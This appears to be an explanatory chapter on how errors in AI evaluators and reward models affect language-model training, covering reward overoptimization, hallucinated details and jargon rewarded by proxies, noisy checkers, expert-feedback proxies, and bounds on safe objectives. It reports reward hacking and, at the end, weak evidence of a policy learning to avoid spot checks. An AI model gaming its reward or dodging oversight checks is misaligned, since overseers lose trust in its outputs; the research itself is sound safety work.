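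Zhu and colleagues provide a small test of this prediction. For the model trained on each of their four subjects, they calculated the guaranteed accuracy on the other three. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guarantee exceeded the untrained model's measured accuracy, so training often helped beyond its own subject. The largest gain was about 26 points, on general knowledge after training on mathematics. After training on database queries, the guarantee for mathematics was 4 points below the untrained model's accuracy. But mathematics and general knowledge both required the final answer in a box, so part of the 26-point gain may again come from learning the format. All four subjects also have answers that a program can check, so the test leaves out most of the breadth Ord has in mind.

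## What happens when the evaluator is wrong

Learning an evaluator's preferences helps the trainer only if those preferences are right. When the evaluator is mistaken, more detailed feedback contains more of its mistakes, and the learner has no way to distinguish them from the rest of the feedback.

### One wrong score

The four outputs again have true scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2, but this time the judge gives C a 10 instead of a 3, perhaps because C cites impressive sources that don't exist. The table shows the new advantages and their correlation with the true scores. In the toy policy that writes each output equally often, this correlation equals the gain in average true quality from a small update, as a share of the largest gain possible from an update of that size.

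| Feedback | A | B | C | D | Correlation without the mistake | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | +1.75 | +0.75 | +2.75 | −5.25 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Ranks | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Pass/fail at 5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Best picked | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.66 | −0.47 |

Picking the best output does the most damage here. It rewards only C, penalizes A as heavily as D, and makes the policy worse. With scores, the mistake affects the whole group, because C's 10 raises the mean and halves A's advantage, even though the judge scored A correctly. But A and B still score far above D, so the policy improves. Pass/fail marks do best because a 10 counts no more than a 5.

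If the judge instead makes a mistake further down the group and gives D a 7, A still wins and the pick is unaffected, but the correlation falls to 0.70 for scores, 0.88 for ranks and 0.47 for pass/fail marks. If the scale has no upper limit, the judge could also give C a 100. That would turn the correlation for scores negative and make the update 13 times as large as the correct one, while the ranks and the pick would be the same as with a 10. A ranking therefore limits the harm from one wrong score, and a pick is affected only by mistakes that change the winner.

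### Why the winner tends to be overrated

An output can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so picking the highest score selects for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's lead over the average divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, half the lead is error.

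Suppose instead that the judge scores 99% of outputs correctly, but the other 1% exploit a blind spot. These always get the top score, although their true quality is 2 points below average. The table compares the two judges.

| Outputs in the group | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors: winner's lead in judged score | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Normal errors: winner's lead in true quality | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
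| Blind spot: chance that an exploiting output wins | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| Blind spot: winner's lead in true quality | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.6 |

With normal errors, the winner of a larger group is more overrated but also better, so enlarging the group never hurts on average. The judge with the blind spot makes far fewer errors, but quality peaks at around 16 outputs and then collapses, because a larger group is more likely to contain an output that exploits the blind spot.

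Other kinds of error have different effects. An evaluator that is equally strict with every output still picks the same winner, as in the first example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### One round of selection and many rounds of training

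One round of picking the best of K outputs can't change the policy much. For K = 256, it moves the policy by at most about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. It also can't make any output more than K times as likely, so if one output in a million exploits a blind spot in the evaluator, at most 64 in a million winners do with K = 64.

Repeated training removes this protection. Suppose the policy learns to match the winners exactly each round, and the trainer then samples new groups of 64 from it. The share of exploiting outputs rises to 0.4% after the second round, 23% after the third and almost 100% after the fourth.

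Gao and colleagues measured how far such optimization can go before it backfires. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, or **proxies**, and then optimized against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward closely followed

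- best-of-K selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α measures how much true reward improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For best-of-K selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using groups of up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted results for groups of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A penalty on KL divergence acted like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence.

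Normally distributed errors alone can't explain why true quality eventually falls, because with only those errors it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

### What recent runs show

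A wrong evaluator does not always make true quality fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against similarly small proxy reward models, then checked the results with two 8-billion-parameter reward models. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in true reward. True reward levelled off and barely declined, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

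Which errors a policy learned to exploit depended on the proxy it was trained with. Wang and colleagues used two proxies with the same accuracy, 79.8%, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model. They asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Policy and proxy | Invents details about nonexistent things, % | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered, % |
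|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83 | 10 |
| Llama, before training | 95 | 21 |
| Qwen, trained against Qwen proxy | 97 | 10 |
| Llama, trained against Qwen proxy | 100 | 10 |
| Qwen, trained against Llama proxy | 17 | 67 |
| Llama, trained against Llama proxy | 30 | 98 |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, while policies trained against the Llama proxy learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The proxies' accuracy did not reveal this difference.

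The same experiments show that training can find errors that selection misses. When the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting came to account for 35% of the unearned reward. Picking the best of up to 256 outputs from the starting policy produced no unearned reward from formatting.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a faster decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a test of 320 questions, it had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

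### How far a given amount of feedback allows

Training a proxy on more comparisons makes it better. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 outputs, the unearned share was 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what M comparisons can achieve. Suppose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each output is relevant to a new prompt with probability q. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

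σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2qM)}),

where KL is the divergence the trainer allows, in nats. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2qM are relevant. The comparisons reveal nothing about the others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones. The highest of n normal values is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

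The maximum number of bits therefore grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the possible gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The formula also suggests limiting the divergence during optimization to about ln(qM), so doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only 0.69 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 outputs per prompt and recorded the highest true reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the test doesn't show which is the better formula. The fit remained good, at 95.1%, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues chose the best stopping point using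 the true reward, which a real trainer usually can't do.

### Random and consistent mistakes by a checker

Pass/fail marks can survive a surprising amount of random error. Suppose a checker passes a share f of incorrect outputs and fails a share m of correct ones, both at random. If the true pass rate is p, the observed pass rate is

f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p = f + (1 − f − m)p.

The average update is therefore scaled by J = 1 − f − m. If J is positive, the update shrinks but still points in the right direction. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing from the marks, and if J is negative, it learns to be wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a phase transition that depends on J, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) assumes that J is positive.

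With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, J is 0.7. If all outputs have gradients of similar length and the baseline is the observed pass rate, the trainer needs about twice as many outputs as with perfect marks to reach the same precision when the pass rate is one half. It needs 20 times as many when the pass rate is 0.01, because most outputs that pass are then wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained models with these error rates. Correcting the updates for the known rates brought average results on six sets of mathematics problems close to those with perfect marks.

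Some researchers report that training still works when 40% of marks are flipped at random. The formula makes this plausible, since J is still 0.2. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real checkers usually apply fixed rules, so their mistakes aren't random. It also found that some supposedly wrong labels in another favourable study were correct.

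A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so the policy can learn to exploit that mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### Updating the proxy with an expert's comments

If a proxy becomes misleading as the policy changes, the trainer can collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs and update the proxy. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the true reward, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated updates.

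In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written comments make these updates more efficient. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert, writing a detailed assessment and giving a score out of 100. A copy of the model being trained served as the proxy.

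Rewarding every output with the expert's score raised that score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The table shows how much of this gain the other methods achieved and how many times fewer expert judgements they used.

| Method | Stories: share of gain | Stories: saving | Plans: share of gain | Plans: saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert feedback | 8% | – | 39% | – |
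| Expert feedback in the proxy's prompt | up to 35% | 50 times | up to 35% | 30 times |
| Proxy fine-tuned on less feedback | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more feedback | 100% | 3 times | 100% | less than 10 times |

Putting the feedback in the prompt saved the most judgements, but for the research plans it did no better than the proxy without feedback. Fine-tuning was much more effective.

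Ye and Benton also trained a proxy for the stories on the scores alone, with as much data as the proxy that achieved the full gain. The policy over-optimized against the scores-only proxy within 200 steps after every update, while the proxy trained on full assessments lasted 800 steps between updates. In another test, a proxy trained on the expert's comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

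This suggests that the comments help a proxy judge unfamiliar outputs. But the proxies trained on full assessments also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the others produced a number directly, so the reasoning may explain part of the difference. The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and uses a language model in place of a human expert.

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a proxy would work. For a small update, the gain in the expert's score is roughly proportional to the average product of the proxy's and the expert's advantages. This is the same idea as the correlations in the table for the four outputs. Proxies with a higher correlation usually did better. But the correlation fell as training went on, and the expert's score sometimes dropped even while the correlation was still positive.

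### How many bits a safe objective might need

These experiments involve modest optimizers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy reward would need if an extremely capable system pursued it. They measure this as the mutual information I(r\*; r̂) between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂. If the designer conveys the true reward through a k-bit message, such as a set of preference labels, I(r\*; r̂) can't exceed k.

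They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result possible when acting without any information. Acting this way is useless but mostly harmless. For instance, a robot with random controls falls over. The lower baseline is the result of skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to the true one, which could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

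In a simplified version of their argument, each outcome has a small probability s of being safe, independently of the others. Circumstances the designer can't foresee determine which outcomes the system can attain, and each outcome is attainable with probability a. One can then sort the outcomes into 1/a lists, only one of which will turn out to be attainable.

The system will choose the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward. Because the designer doesn't know which list it will be, the proxy's favourite on most lists must be safe. If the system is to end up with a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

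(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

The bracket is the KL divergence between a probability v of safety and a probability s of safety. With v = 0.9 and s = 0.001, it is 8.5 bits. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits. If each is attainable one time in a billion, it needs at least 8.5 billion.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger totals in practice. For a coding agent, one complete outcome includes every future prompt, test and log, and might take terabytes to describe. The designer might need to account for millions or billions of such outcomes. The researchers conclude that almost any fixed objective based on outcomes would lead to catastrophe if a sufficiently capable system pursued it.

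The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The reward must depend only on outcomes, not on how the system achieves them, and must be unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. The designer must fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment, and the system must then know that environment perfectly and find the best possible strategy. The main theorem also assumes that knowing one outcome's reward doesn't help predict another's.

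That last assumption is the easiest to challenge, because people don't judge every possible future separately. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The factor 1/a then depends on how often the system can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that the factor can stay as large as before, because similar outcomes may be attainable only together. But if a broad safe group, such as "the power grid keeps running as before", is almost always attainable, the factor is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 8.5 bits in the example. The minimum therefore depends heavily on how much people's preferences generalize in this way, which the theorem doesn't settle.

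Another reply is to keep asking for feedback. In the simplified case, once the system knows which list is attainable, the designer needs to identify a safe outcome only on that list, so the feedback required falls from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits. This works only if the designer can recognize a bad plan before the system carries it out. Marklund and colleagues list continual feedback as a possible remedy and leave its conditions to future work.

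Limiting the system's optimization also helps. They prove that, under a mild condition, very few bits can be enough for a proxy that improves on uninformed behaviour, provided that a KL penalty keeps the system close enough to that behaviour. This result resembles the rising part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but staying close to uninformed behaviour also limits how useful the system can be.

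Today's models usually stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximize a reward when people use them. Marklund and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models are safe.

### More feedback and correct feedback

The theorem counts only information about the true reward, so even a large number of labels may not provide enough. More labels average out an evaluator's random errors but not its consistent ones, as with the biased judges discussed earlier. A reply from a consistently wrong evaluator can still carry a full bit about that evaluator's preferences.

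Oversight therefore needs enough feedback and a separate check on whether that feedback is right. Wang and colleagues tested such checks by sending a random share of outputs to the more reliable reward models during training. Each checked output received the reliable model's reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had greatly overrated it. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer, so that the expected penalty stayed the same.

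| Share of outputs checked | Size of fine | Lowest advantage | Wins against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1.3 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | −28.7 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | −7.5 | 71.4% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with heavy ones, partly because rare, heavy penalties let a few outputs dominate each update, as a score of 100 would in the group of four. Wang and colleagues also tried checking only outputs that a second proxy scored much lower than the first did. This was about as effective as making the same number of checks at random. But slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which is weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid checks.
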